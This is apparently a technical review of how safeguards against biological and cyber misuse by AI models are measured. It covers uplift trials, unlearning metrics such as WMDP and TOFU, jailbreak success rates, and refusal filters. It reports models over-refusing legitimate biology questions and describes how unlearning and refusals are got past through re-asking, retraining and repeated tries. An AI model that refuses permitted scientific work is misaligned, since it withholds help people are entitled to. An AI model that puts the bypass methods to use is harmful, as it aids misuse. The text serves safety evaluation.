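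Past cases suggest that people with scientific training might attempt biological attacks. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate training in science, and US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a government biodefence researcher. A person with partial training may lack only one technique, which a model could supply. Trained users know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so they will probably benefit from a new model before novices do. A developer that waits until a model helps novices could therefore miss an earlier danger from trained users.

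Experts are harder to study because they are scarce and differ widely in what they know. Anthropic's separate threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns well-resourced teams. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, found that the company's evidence may have come from fewer than ten experts, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" such teams and now covers those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic reported that its models may give significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

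The relevant population for a claim about a safeguard is the people the safeguard is meant to stop. Unlearning may remove a fact that a novice needs but a virologist already knows. An expert who is refused may be able to break the project into routine questions that a beginner would not think to ask. A result for novices therefore gives little assurance about experts, and a developer worried about both groups needs a separate claim and evidence for each.

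### When users can switch models

Suppose 5 per cent of people succeed at a task with the internet alone, 15 per cent with model A and 14 per cent with a rival, model B. The developer of A then removes the capability completely. The success rate falls by 10 points, to 5 per cent, among users who stay with A, and by 1 point, to 14 per cent, among those who switch to B. If a share *s* of A's users stay, the average fall is 10*s* + 1(1 − *s*) points. If 30 per cent stay, the average fall is 3 + 0.7 = 3.7 points.

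| Who removes the capability | Success of the 30% who would stay with A | Success of the 70% who would switch to B | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| A only | 5% | 14% | 11.3% |
| A and B | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A trial that kept everyone on model A would measure a removal effect of 10 points. The developer could truthfully say that A no longer gives any uplift, but not that the safeguard prevents 100 successes per 1,000 attempts by A's users. The calculated number is 37, which may still be too high because it assumes that people who switch models are no more capable than people who stay. The most determined users are probably the most likely to switch, and their share is hard to measure outside a trial.

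An industry-wide claim can be much stronger. If B's developer also removes the capability, and no other model offers it, the success rate of A's original users all drops to 5 per cent. B's decision then lowers their average success by a further 6.3 points, more than A's own safeguard did. If B had acted first, A's safeguard would have lowered it by the full 10 points. The value of one developer's safeguard therefore depends on what the others have already done. Anterola and colleagues quote a similar admission from Google DeepMind that its framework reduces risk effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

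Both developers can use the same arithmetic to justify doing nothing. A's developer can say that its unprotected model adds only 1 point to what B already offers, and B's developer can say that its model adds nothing to A. Both statements are true, but if neither developer adds safeguards, users keep the whole uplift. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that the company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Whether an adjustment increases that risk depends on the comparison. An unprotected A adds only 1 point to what B already offers, but it adds 10 points to a market in which both companies have safeguards.

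Testing an industry-wide claim requires a trial in which participants can use every model they could realistically obtain. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) came closer than most trials because its novices could consult several models. Such a trial should also include older open-weight models, since nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded.

### Context of use and a template

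Drug regulators limit a validated measurement to the uses its evidence supports. FDA's *Context of Use Transcript* explains that a context of use names a measurement, states its purpose and lists the conditions under which it is qualified. The agency has accepted total kidney volume, together with age and a measure of kidney function, for selecting patients for trials in an inherited kidney disease. Treating a smaller kidney as proof that a drug works would be a different use and would need its own evidence. Researchers with little data can begin with a limited context and expand it later.

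A hazardous-knowledge score could have a context of use too. It might initially be "to rank versions of one model, unlearned by the same method, by how much they help novices with one laboratory task". Using it for data filtering, for experts or for models that users have retrained would each require more evidence. Before anyone can validate a score for such a use, however, they need a claim about people, which could take this form:

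> Replacing [the unmodified model] with [the safeguarded model] lowers the success rate of [actors] attempting [task and end point] by at least [number] percentage points. The actors have [time and number of tries] and [comparison tools], and they [may/may not] use other models.

The two versions below use invented figures and a harmless task, so the developer would have to extend the safeguard to cover that task. For unlearning:

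> Replacing an open-weight model with its unlearned version lowers participants' success rate by at least 5 percentage points when they try to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. The participants are adults with one college biology course and no laboratory experience. Success means that mass spectrometry confirms the protein within four weeks and two tries. Participants have a teaching laboratory and web search, but they may not use other models or retrain the one they are given.

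For refusals:

> Replacing a hosted model with a version trained to refuse lowers the success rate of pairs of biology graduates by at least 3 percentage points when they try to write a complete protocol for the same task. Each pair has two weeks and any number of tries, and may use web search, a university library and any other available model. Experts who do not know which model a pair had grade the protocols.

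Even if a model declined every request, the refusal claim would still fail if the graduates could get the protocol from the library or a competitor.

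## Checking what an unlearning score measures

A lower unlearning score can predict less help for users only if the model has lost knowledge, or at least the ability to pass it on. Researchers have looked for that loss in multiple-choice answers, the wording of free-form answers, and the model's internal activity. They have also checked some of these measurements on models with known training histories, and tried to recover apparently lost knowledge from models with low scores.

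### The WMDP test

Most work on removing hazardous knowledge uses WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The current set has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry (an early version of the paper counted 4,157). Academics and technical consultants wrote questions about topics that lead up to dangerous knowledge, border on it or form one component of it, because a public set of questions about the dangerous knowledge itself would help attackers. Every question has four options, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. Testers count whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so the model does not have to write anything.

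The general-knowledge score that papers report alongside an unlearning score usually comes from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. *The WMDP Benchmark* introduces an unlearning method that lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, while MMLU fell only from 58.5 to 57.0. A rival method left the biology score at 59.5 and lowered MMLU by 13 points. By the usual standard, only the first method succeeded. But its MMLU average hides sharp drops in introductory virology and computer security, material that students and defenders also need.

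*The WMDP Benchmark* argues that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. It does not argue that a high-scoring model is dangerous, since such a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a plan. The paper also claims to have shown that lower-scoring models are less capable of malicious use, but its only evidence for this is the comparison between the public questions and the 122 withheld ones.

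### Guessing from the answer options

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the biology part of WMDP, only about four points below their unfiltered model. A model could therefore score 46 per cent without knowing any biology, and a safeguard could lower that to 25 per cent, the score expected from random guessing, by disrupting the model's tendency to pick long answers, without removing any knowledge.

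The researchers made two corrected versions of the biology test. To make one of them, they showed three other language models the answer options without the questions and removed every question that all three got right. This removed nearly a third of the 1,273 questions, leaving 868. If the models had chosen at random, all three would have been right on about one question in 64.

The other version, with 1,076 questions, does not show the model the options. The researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers separately, correct for length, and count the most probable answer as the model's choice. They had to drop questions that make no sense without a list, such as those with the option "all of the above".

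Which safeguard appears to work better depends on the version of the test. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a finished model's processing of hazardous text, gave slightly lower scores than data filtering on the multiple-choice version, but slightly higher scores when the model could not see the options. A developer could therefore make either safeguard look better by choosing the version of the test.

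A failed experiment by the same team gives another reason to distrust these scores. The team had a language model rewrite hazardous-biology papers to make their contents false, then added them to the training data, hoping to reduce the filtered models' knowledge further. The models' test scores often went up instead. The false papers are very unlikely to have taught the models true biology, and the researchers suspect that the biological style of the text helped the models exploit cues in the test.

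People who ask a model for help do not normally supply four possible answers, so the version without options is closer to real use. But it still measures only whether the model ranks a correct sentence written by someone else above incorrect ones. A user needs the model to write that sentence itself, usually along with many others in a sensible order.

### Facts that survive in other words

In some unlearning tests, the model has to write its answers. The best known is TOFU, which contains questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on these questions and answers, then try to make it forget some of the authors. Because the authors are invented, the model cannot have learned about them anywhere else. A common score on TOFU is ROUGE, which measures how many words the model's answer shares with the original answer.

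*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* gives an example of how ROUGE can mislead. Before unlearning, a model answered a question about one author by saying that she typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. After unlearning, it still gave the main fact, answering, "She mainly writes in English," even though ROUGE had fallen from 1.00 to 0.20 and the probability of the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06.

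The researchers call this spurious unlearning. They explain that the probabilities of all of a model's possible answers must add up to one, so training that makes one answer less likely makes others more likely. The answers that gain most tend to be those that were already likely, and many are paraphrases of the one the model was supposed to forget.

In another example, a different unlearning method reduced a model to repeating the word "always". It scored zero on every measure, which looks like perfect forgetting. This model would be less helpful to everyone, including an attacker, while the paraphrasing model would help an attacker about as much as before unlearning. These are two chosen examples from one small model, so they do not show how often either failure occurs, but they do show that a model can score low after losing no information or nearly all of it.

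### Testing the metrics on models with a known history

A more systematic check requires many models, some known to have learned the facts and others known not to have. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) built such a collection from a model with about one billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They trained 30 copies on material that included 400 TOFU questions and answers, presented in different forms such as biographies or paraphrases. They trained another 30 on similar material without those facts, then applied twelve metrics to all 60 models.

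A good metric should give higher scores to the models that learned the facts. The researchers measured this with the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than one without it. An AUC of 1 means the metric separates the groups perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. Pairing each of the 30 models in one group with each of the 30 in the other gives 900 pairs. ROUGE had an AUC of 0.79, so it ranked about 711 of them correctly.

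The researchers next tested whether each metric's scores held up when the models were changed. They started with about 400 models, each treated with one of eight unlearning methods. For each metric, they kept only the models that counted as having forgotten under that metric and had lost no more than a fifth of their general usefulness. They then compressed these models by storing their parameters less precisely. Compression adds no knowledge, so a rise in the score suggests that some of the knowledge was there all along. If a score rises from 0.20 to 0.25, the metric gets 0.20/0.25 = 0.8 for stability. If the score stays the same or falls, the metric gets 1.

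Another test retrained the models on the forgotten facts. Any model will learn from this, so each one was compared with a model that had never seen the facts. If that model's score rises by 0.3 and the unlearned model's by 0.6, the metric gets 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, because the unlearned model's score rose twice as much as it should have if the model had truly forgotten.

| Metric | What it measures | Separating the two groups (AUC) | Stability under compression | Stability under retraining |
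|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | Words shared with the original answer | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Extraction Strength | How little of the answer the model needs to see before it completes the rest exactly | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth Ratio | How probable the model finds true answers compared with false ones | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Paraphrased probability | How probable the model finds a reworded true answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
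| Loss-based membership test | How unsurprising the model finds the original text | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Extraction Strength was the best metric overall. Truth Ratio separated the groups slightly better but did worse under retraining, so many of the models whose Truth Ratio scores indicated that the knowledge was gone must have kept something that let them relearn it quickly. ROUGE was mediocre on both tests.

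The twelve metrics did not include accuracy on multiple-choice questions, the kind of score WMDP gives. In October 2026, *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues) repeated the exercise with a model that handles both images and text, and included a similar metric, classification accuracy, which counts how often the model picks the right option. Its AUC was only 0.604. It was very stable, scoring 0.978 under compression and 0.930 under retraining, but stability means little in a metric that barely separates the two groups because, as Dorna and colleagues point out, a score that never changed would also be perfectly stable.

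The ranking of the other metrics also changed. BLEU, another measure of shared wording, came first of thirteen, and ROUGE came second, with an AUC of 0.870 and a score of 0.964 under retraining. The KS-Test, a statistical comparison with a model that had never seen the facts, had the highest AUC, 0.991, but scored only 0.727 under retraining. A metric of forgetting therefore also has a context of use, which includes the type of model and the set of facts.

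### Looking for the knowledge inside the model

An unlearned model may process a fact correctly through most of its layers and suppress it only near the end. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) introduces a metric to detect this. It requires three versions of a model: the original that learned the fact, one that never saw it, and the unlearned one.

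The researchers ask the original model a question and, at one layer, replace its activations with those of the model that was never trained on the fact. If the correct answer becomes much less probable, that layer normally carries the fact. They then repeat this with activations from the unlearned model. If the probability drops by the same amount, the unlearned model has lost the fact at that layer. If the probability doesn't change, the fact is still there in a form the original model can use. Dividing the second drop by the first gives a score between 0 (intact) and 1 (erased). The researchers average this score over the layers, giving more weight to those that carry more of the fact.

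One example is a model trained to answer "I don't know" to a question about an author whose genre is historical fiction. At layer 13, activations from the model that never saw the fact lowered the log-probability of the answer by 1.299, while those from the unlearned model lowered it by 0.299, a ratio of 0.23. The score over all the layers was 0.209, so most of the fact remained. An older technique, which applies the model's own output stage directly to each layer's activations, gave 0.801, which would have indicated that the fact was mostly erased.

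On the same kind of test that Dorna and colleagues used, the new metric had an AUC of 0.971 and scored 0.968 under compression and 0.900 under retraining, the best overall result of 20 metrics. Lee and colleagues also tightened the stability formulas to penalize a misleading fall in a metric as well as a rise. ROUGE then scored only 0.203 under retraining. The formula may not explain the whole difference from Dorna and colleagues' result, because Lee and colleagues used 150 unlearned models instead of about 400.

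Developers rarely have a version of their model that never saw the unwanted material. Without one, Lee and colleagues could still use the metric to rank 150 unlearned models in almost the same order as they could with one, but they could not tell how close any model was to complete forgetting. They have also tested the metric only on short facts, such as a name or a genre, which are very different from a laboratory protocol.

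All the text-based checks used biographies of invented authors, and the main comparisons used models with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A model learns these biographies in a little extra training, and nothing else it knows depends on them. Knowledge of virology comes from many thousands of documents and overlaps with ordinary biology, so a model can know part of it or infer a missing piece from what remains. The best metric for biographies may well do badly on virology. The filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues published would allow a more relevant check, because only the unfiltered model was trained on most of the hazardous biology.

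Even a metric with a perfect result on such a check would measure what a model knows, not how much it helps a user. Extraction Strength detects well whether a model has learned a text, but it tests for the exact wording, which hardly any user needs. The activation metric can detect a fact that the model will never state in conversation. Such a fact may be harmless if a company runs the model on its own servers, but it is a warning sign in an open-weight model, because somebody can retrain the model until it states the fact.

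### Asking again

Most tests ask a question once, but chatbot users often repeat or challenge it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) retested models that had scored at or near chance on the biology part of WMDP.

When the models were told which answers were wrong, their accuracy typically rose to around 70 per cent. This should be compared with a baseline of 50 per cent, which is what a model would average if it got a quarter of the questions right and then guessed among the three remaining options on the others. To get this gain, a user would also have to know that the first answer was wrong, and someone who knows that may not need much help.

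More worryingly, the score of a Llama-3-8B model unlearned with a common method rose from 24.9 to 47.8 per cent when the model was merely asked to reconsider, without being told whether its answer was right. The original Llama, given the same prompt, went from 66.9 to 65.5, so the prompt does not improve answers in general. The rise must come from knowledge that the unlearning had suppressed. Zephyr-7B, unlearned with the same method, went only from 24.7 to 25.1. With the Llama models, even an earlier conversation on an unrelated subject brought back some of the knowledge.

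RMU, the unlearning method from the later version of the WMDP paper, held up much better. When the Llama model trained with it was asked to reconsider, its score stayed at 27 per cent. But Pan and Wang noticed that this model changed its answer only 18 per cent of the time when told it was wrong, whereas the original Llama nearly always did. They suspect that RMU had made the model rigid rather than removed the knowledge. This distinction matters if an attacker can change the model, but it may not matter much for misuse through a chat window, since a model that keeps repeating wrong answers is no more useful to an attacker than one that lacks the knowledge.

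### Undoing the removal by retraining

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well unlearning survives when an attacker can tamper with the model as well as prompt it. The study covered 65 models, made up of versions of Llama-3-8B saved at different stages of unlearning with eight methods, plus one model published by another team. The models went through eleven stress tests, five that worked only through the prompt and six that tampered with the model's activations or parameters. The table gives results for the unaltered model and four of the methods. Fluency is a score for written answers, from 0 to 1.

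| Model | WMDP biology score | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered Llama-3-8B | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Circuit breaking looks excellent when tested only with prompts, but retraining undid nearly all of its effect. Every method that left the model usable lost more than 30 points of its apparent effect within 16 training steps (single adjustments of the model's parameters). TAR, which was designed to resist tampering, was the exception, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model often struggled to write fluent sentences. One step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

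Retraining a model on unrelated text is a better test of whether it still has hazardous knowledge than retraining it on biology, which could teach it some biology, though very little in sixteen steps. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on ordinary encyclopaedia articles. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their hazardous-biology scores, while the scores of models trained on filtered data did not change. The articles could not have taught either group the missing facts, so the circuit-broken models must have had them all along.

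The filtered models also withstood deliberate retraining on hazardous biology much better than the unlearned ones. They still showed substantial resistance after O'Brien and colleagues had retrained them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). This is the best evidence so far that a low score can mean the model lacks the knowledge. But the attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and a determined group could continue for far longer. The models were also weak from the start, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one reached 50 per cent on WMDP's biology questions. A stronger model might learn faster or infer more from the biology that the filter left in.

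The filtered models could still use a passage pasted into the prompt, but adding circuit breaking stopped this. However, every defence failed when retraining was combined with a passage in the prompt. Anyone who can download and retrain a model and find the right paper can do this, though they already have more skill than most novices.

Novices may not need to do the retraining themselves, because one capable person can do it and publish the result. For a separate experiment on refusals, Che and colleagues downloaded nine models from the internet, including a version of Llama that somebody had already retrained to comply with harmful requests. When a developer releases a model's weights, the score after tampering is therefore probably a better guide than the original score to what even an unskilled user could eventually get.

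Users can normally attack a model that stays on the developer's servers only through the prompt, and no tester can try every prompt. Che and colleagues tested whether tampering with a model could indicate how well untried prompts would work. For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two retraining attacks raised the WMDP score at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks. AISI then contributed a private attack that most of the team had not seen, and retraining matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. If retraining recovers little of the removed knowledge, a new prompt will probably recover little too.

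A high score after retraining does not mean that prompt attacks can recover as much. For circuit breaking, retraining raised the score to 66 per cent, while the best prompt attack raised it only to 28, so the tampering result is a cautious upper limit and not an estimate. The 65 models all derive from one original, and most are successive versions from the same eight training runs, so they are less varied than 65 independently trained models would be. The study also compares attacks only by their effect on WMDP scores, so a developer can use it to judge how much knowledge an attacker might recover, but not how much that knowledge would help the attacker.

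### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot applied capability removal to a model near the frontier, a more realistic case than most of these experiments. The company removed hacking material from the training data before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). This lowered the model's score on the company's hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, but the previous model, Kimi K3, had scored only 33 per cent.

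Both comparisons are correct, but they measure different things. The removal lowered the score by 9.5 points, which is the figure to use in judging the safeguard. The new model still scored 48 points higher than its predecessor, compared with 57.5 points higher without the removal, so the safeguard prevented about a sixth of the increase. Someone who switched from Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro would get a much better hacking tool, even though the company truthfully announced that it had reduced the new model's hacking ability.

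The figures come from Moonshot, which published them in a launch post, not a technical report, and nobody outside the company could check them before the weights came out (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). The size of the test also matters. NIST, the US standards agency, had to estimate Kimi K3's cyber capability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and warned that its estimate was less certain than those for other models. On a test of that length, a fall of 9.5 points would amount to about four tasks, too few to rule out chance.

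It is also unclear how long the reduction will last. According to Maier, the new model differs from Kimi K3 mainly in its later training. If Moonshot removed the material only at that stage, the underlying model may have kept what it had already learned about hacking. In that case, the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues found in models filtered from the beginning might not apply.

A hacking test has one advantage over WMDP. According to Maier, Moonshot measured the ability to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in software. A model that writes one has done part of an attacker's work, which it has not done by answering a multiple-choice biology question. But even if the score were exactly the chance of breaking into each target, the fall from 90.5 to 81 would matter less to an attacker with a choice of targets. If those chances were independent, an attacker who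 tried two targets would break into at least one 96 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent had Moonshot removed nothing.

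## Checking what a refusal score measures

A refusal score depends on what testers ask, how often they ask it and who decides whether a reply counts as help. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests a model declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that testers get the model to answer, usually by altering the request to get past the safeguard (a bypass, or "jailbreak"). Over-refusal is the share of legitimate requests the model declines. Effort is the time, money or number of tries a tester needs to defeat the safeguard.

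### Requests, judges and tries

A refusal rate can depend heavily on the list of requests. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular list, ask for bomb-making instructions. A model could gain nearly five percentage points on its refusal rate by learning to refuse that one request. Their own list has 313 requests in six categories that the major developers all prohibit, such as violence and illegal goods. They chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that graders could check the answers and researchers could publish them safely. This is sensible, but it means a model that answered all 313 would give an attacker little that a search engine does not. The list therefore measures a model's willingness to help with harm but can't measure uplift.

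The choice of judge matters even more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared three automatic judges on eight attacks against three small open-weight models, using 50 requests from AdvBench. The first judge counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the second was a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third was a language model that followed the StrongREJECT scoring instructions. For one attack, they counted 144, 94 and 4 successes respectively in 150 cases. When the researchers read 50 of the replies, they found that 31 only restated the request. The language model was not always the strictest judge, since on another attack it counted 56 successes and the classifier counted none. Nobody had checked these judges against independent labels, so the comparison shows how far they disagree but not which is right.

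Souly and colleagues compared judges with five people, who rated 1,361 replies for how much harmful help they gave, on a scale converted to run from 0 to 1. Searching for refusal phrases overrated the replies by 0.48 on average, while the StrongREJECT judge overrated them by 0.01. For one model, the phrase search tended to rank attacks in the opposite order from people (a correlation of −0.39, against 0.85 for StrongREJECT), so a developer who relied on it would have tended to prioritize the less useful attacks.

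The number of tries also affects the attack success rate, because testers usually count a request as answered if any try succeeds. When Nguyen and colleagues changed how many tries two attacks got against one model, and how one of them used its tries, the attack that had led by 32 percentage points ended up 50 points behind. Scores also rarely reflect how severe the harm is. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates and only 36 distinguished levels of harm.

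### Empty answers and helpful refusals

A reply that does not refuse may be incoherent, off the subject or too vague to use. The StrongREJECT score tries to allow for this:

*Score* = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 0 or 1. The judge also rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, and both ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A reply rated 0.75 for being specific and 0.25 for being convincing scores 0.5. An empty reply scores 0, the same as a refusal.

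The formula is worse at detecting the opposite problem, a reply that contains a refusal but still helps the user. Suppose a model explains four steps of a procedure and declines to give the fifth. If the judge marks the reply as a refusal, it scores 0, even though the user has most of the procedure. A phrase search makes the same mistake. Both methods also miss help the user received earlier in the conversation, before the question that the model declined.

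### How good the answers are after a bypass

Souly and colleagues noticed that the attacks that got the most replies also tended to make the replies worse. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this loss using questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, got past the refusals with eight existing attacks, and compared the answers with those of the original model. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy lost, counting only the questions the model answered. If accuracy falls from 90 to 45 per cent, the tax is 50 per cent. Some attacks barely reduced accuracy, but the worst cut accuracy in mathematics by 92 per cent. An attack can therefore have a near-perfect success rate and still give its user mostly wrong answers.

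This protection seems to be disappearing as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used five sets of science questions to test 28 attacks on the company's models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1 per cent of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, with the most time to think, lost 7.7 per cent on average, and the strongest attack reduced its accuracy by only 2 per cent. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on any meaningful loss when arguing that a model is safe. Anthropic has since released more capable models.

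The real loss could be somewhat larger than these figures. For each attack, the researchers tried ten ways of posing the questions and reported the best result, which an attacker without the answer key could not identify. All the questions were multiple-choice, and the loss was greater where the model had to reason. It was 21.8 per cent across all the models on the most demanding set, compared with 12.0 per cent on WMDP's biology questions. In a preliminary test on a longer task that Opus 4.6 carried out by itself, the loss from a selection of the attacks was 40 per cent. Getting past the safeguard may therefore still make a model a fair amount worse at producing a long, correct procedure.

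### What persistence does to a refusal rate

A user can ask again after a refusal. If a model refuses each try with probability *r* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one answer in *K* tries is 1 − *r*^*K*. With a refusal rate of 95 per cent and 50 tries, this chance is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent.

| Refusal rate | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
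| 95% | 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

Raising the refusal rate from 99 to 99.9 per cent cuts the chance that at least one of 50 tries succeeds from 39 per cent to 5. Most lists of requests are too short to detect such a difference. A model that declined all 313 StrongREJECT requests could still have a true refusal rate as low as about 99.05 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries would be 38 per cent.

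Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of repeating requests to Llama 2, a small model from 2023. The model gave no harmful answers when they made each of the 50 requests once, without any attack. They then made each request 100 times in the same words. According to the language-model judge, the model gave at least one harmful answer to half of the requests. The figure was 42 per cent by one researcher's informal reading and 100 per cent by the phrase search.

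Real tries are not independent, and this can shift the result either way. If a model always refuses some requests and always answers others, repeating a request doesn't help. A 95 per cent refusal rate might mean that the model answers every request one time in twenty, or that it answers one request in twenty every time. In the second case, the chance of getting an answer to a given request in 50 tries is 5 per cent rather than 92 per cent. Some current models seem closer to the second pattern. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, put 120 biology prompts to Claude Opus 4.5 three times each, and the model refused the same ones every time.

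Most people who want an answer, however, will change the question between tries, and may learn something from each refusal. If the chance of an answer starts at 1 per cent and rises by a tenth of a point with every try, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is 83 per cent, compared with 39 per cent if the user learns nothing. Trying different kinds of attack also helps. The best single attack that Souly and colleagues tried on GPT-4o scored 0.74 on average, but choosing the best of their 37 attacks for each request gave 0.95. The simple formula therefore overstates what a user gains by resending the same words, and probably understates what a resourceful attacker gains, unless the developer bans the account first.

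A harmful task also tends to need more than one answer. If a user needs ten and can make 50 independent tries at each, a 99 per cent refusal rate leaves about one chance in 10,000 of getting all ten. The chance is that low only if success on one answer doesn't help with the others. But some bypasses are "universal", meaning they work on a wide range of harmful requests, so a user who has found one can get the other nine answers with little extra effort.

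### Separating an added filter from the model behind it

A biology assistant often has two layers that can refuse a request. The company that provides the underlying model may decline it, and the assistant's developer may add a filter that checks whatever the model drafts. The assistant's overall refusal rate does not show which layer produced the refusals. Mahato devised a way to measure each layer's share.

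Let *P* be 1 if the provider refuses a request and 0 if it doesn't. Let *D* be 1 if the added filter intervenes, by attaching a warning, removing text or refusing. The final result is

*I* = *P* + (1 − *P*)*D*

The factor (1 − *P*) is there because the filter never sees a draft for a request that the provider has refused. Mahato applied this to matched requests on the same topics, some benign and some "dual-use", meaning that the answer could serve research or harm. Selectivity, *S*, is the intervention rate on the dual-use requests minus the rate on the benign ones. A system that blocks everything has a selectivity of zero, as does one that blocks nothing. Averaging the two terms of the formula over each group splits selectivity exactly into two parts:

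*S* = *S*(provider) + Δ*S*(filter)

The main test used 47 dual-use requests and 47 benign ones. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the underlying model, two of the added filters gave these results:

| Added filter | Dual-use requests stopped | Benign requests stopped | Selectivity | Filter's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 21 | 55.3 points | – |
| Rules based on wording | 47 | 21 | 55.3 points | 0.0 |
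| A Gemini model as moderator | 47 | 23 | 51.1 points | −4.3 |

The provider had refused all the dual-use requests and 45 per cent of the benign ones, which accounts for all 55.3 points. Anyone who looked only at the final refusals would have judged both filters successful. The −4.3 arose because the moderator returned garbled output for two benign requests, and the study's rules counted this as an intervention.

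These results do not show that the filters were useless, because no dual-use request reached them. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused nothing, so it provided a proper test of the filters. With that model, the moderator added 6.4 points and the wording rules added 2.1, but neither figure was clearly different from zero.

Both Opus combinations met the standard that Mahato set in advance, which required selectivity above zero and intervention on no more than 20 per cent of legitimate questions, allowing for sampling error. But the legitimate questions came from LAB-Bench, a test of routine biology research skills, and hardly any were close enough to a sensitive subject to trigger a refusal. The benign requests in the matched set are probably closer to what a vaccine researcher would ask, and the two combinations stopped 45 and 49 per cent of those.

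Mahato then applied the 20 per cent limit to 104 new pairs of requests. Selectivity stayed well above zero, but the two combinations blocked 30 and 40 per cent of the benign requests, so both failed. Adjusting the filters could not have brought either under the limit, because Opus alone had refused 31 of the 104 benign requests and adding a filter cannot lower that number. In an earlier round, two other Claude models had refused about a third of 181 legitimate biology questions, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini had refused none. A developer can easily raise a refusal rate by turning away scientists, so the rate means little unless the over-refusal rate is reported with it.

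An intervention may also leave much of the help in place. In the same early round, when a Claude model acting as moderator intervened, about 84 per cent of the draft's text survived on average. Mahato therefore tested whether automatic judges could tell what remained in an answer. Three language models compared pairs of answers that differed by a known edit, such as an added sentence with a placeholder for an exact setting, and rated them on several criteria at once. To qualify, a judge had to identify the direction of the change at least 90 per cent of the time overall and 80 per cent on every criterion, and pass several other checks. None of the three qualified, as they scored 36 to 59 per cent overall and 0 to 22 per cent on their worst criterion.

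Part of the trouble was how Mahato asked the question. When the same models had to say only whether one answer contained more, less or the same amount of one named thing, they matched the known edit 79 to 93 per cent of the time. The result is also compatible with the good record of the StrongREJECT judge, which rates whole replies. A judge can be good at telling a useful reply from an empty one and still miss the loss of a single sentence, which may be all that a filter removes.

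Mahato makes no claim about biological risk. The study had no qualified judge, so it could show that a system had intervened but not that it had withheld anything useful. The labels for which requests deserve a refusal came with the datasets, and independent experts had not confirmed the labels for the 104 new pairs. Nobody used the answers to attempt anything, so the study cannot show whether a refusal would have made a person less likely to succeed. A planned repeat with another provider's model could not be run because the model was unavailable.

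### Filter models in use

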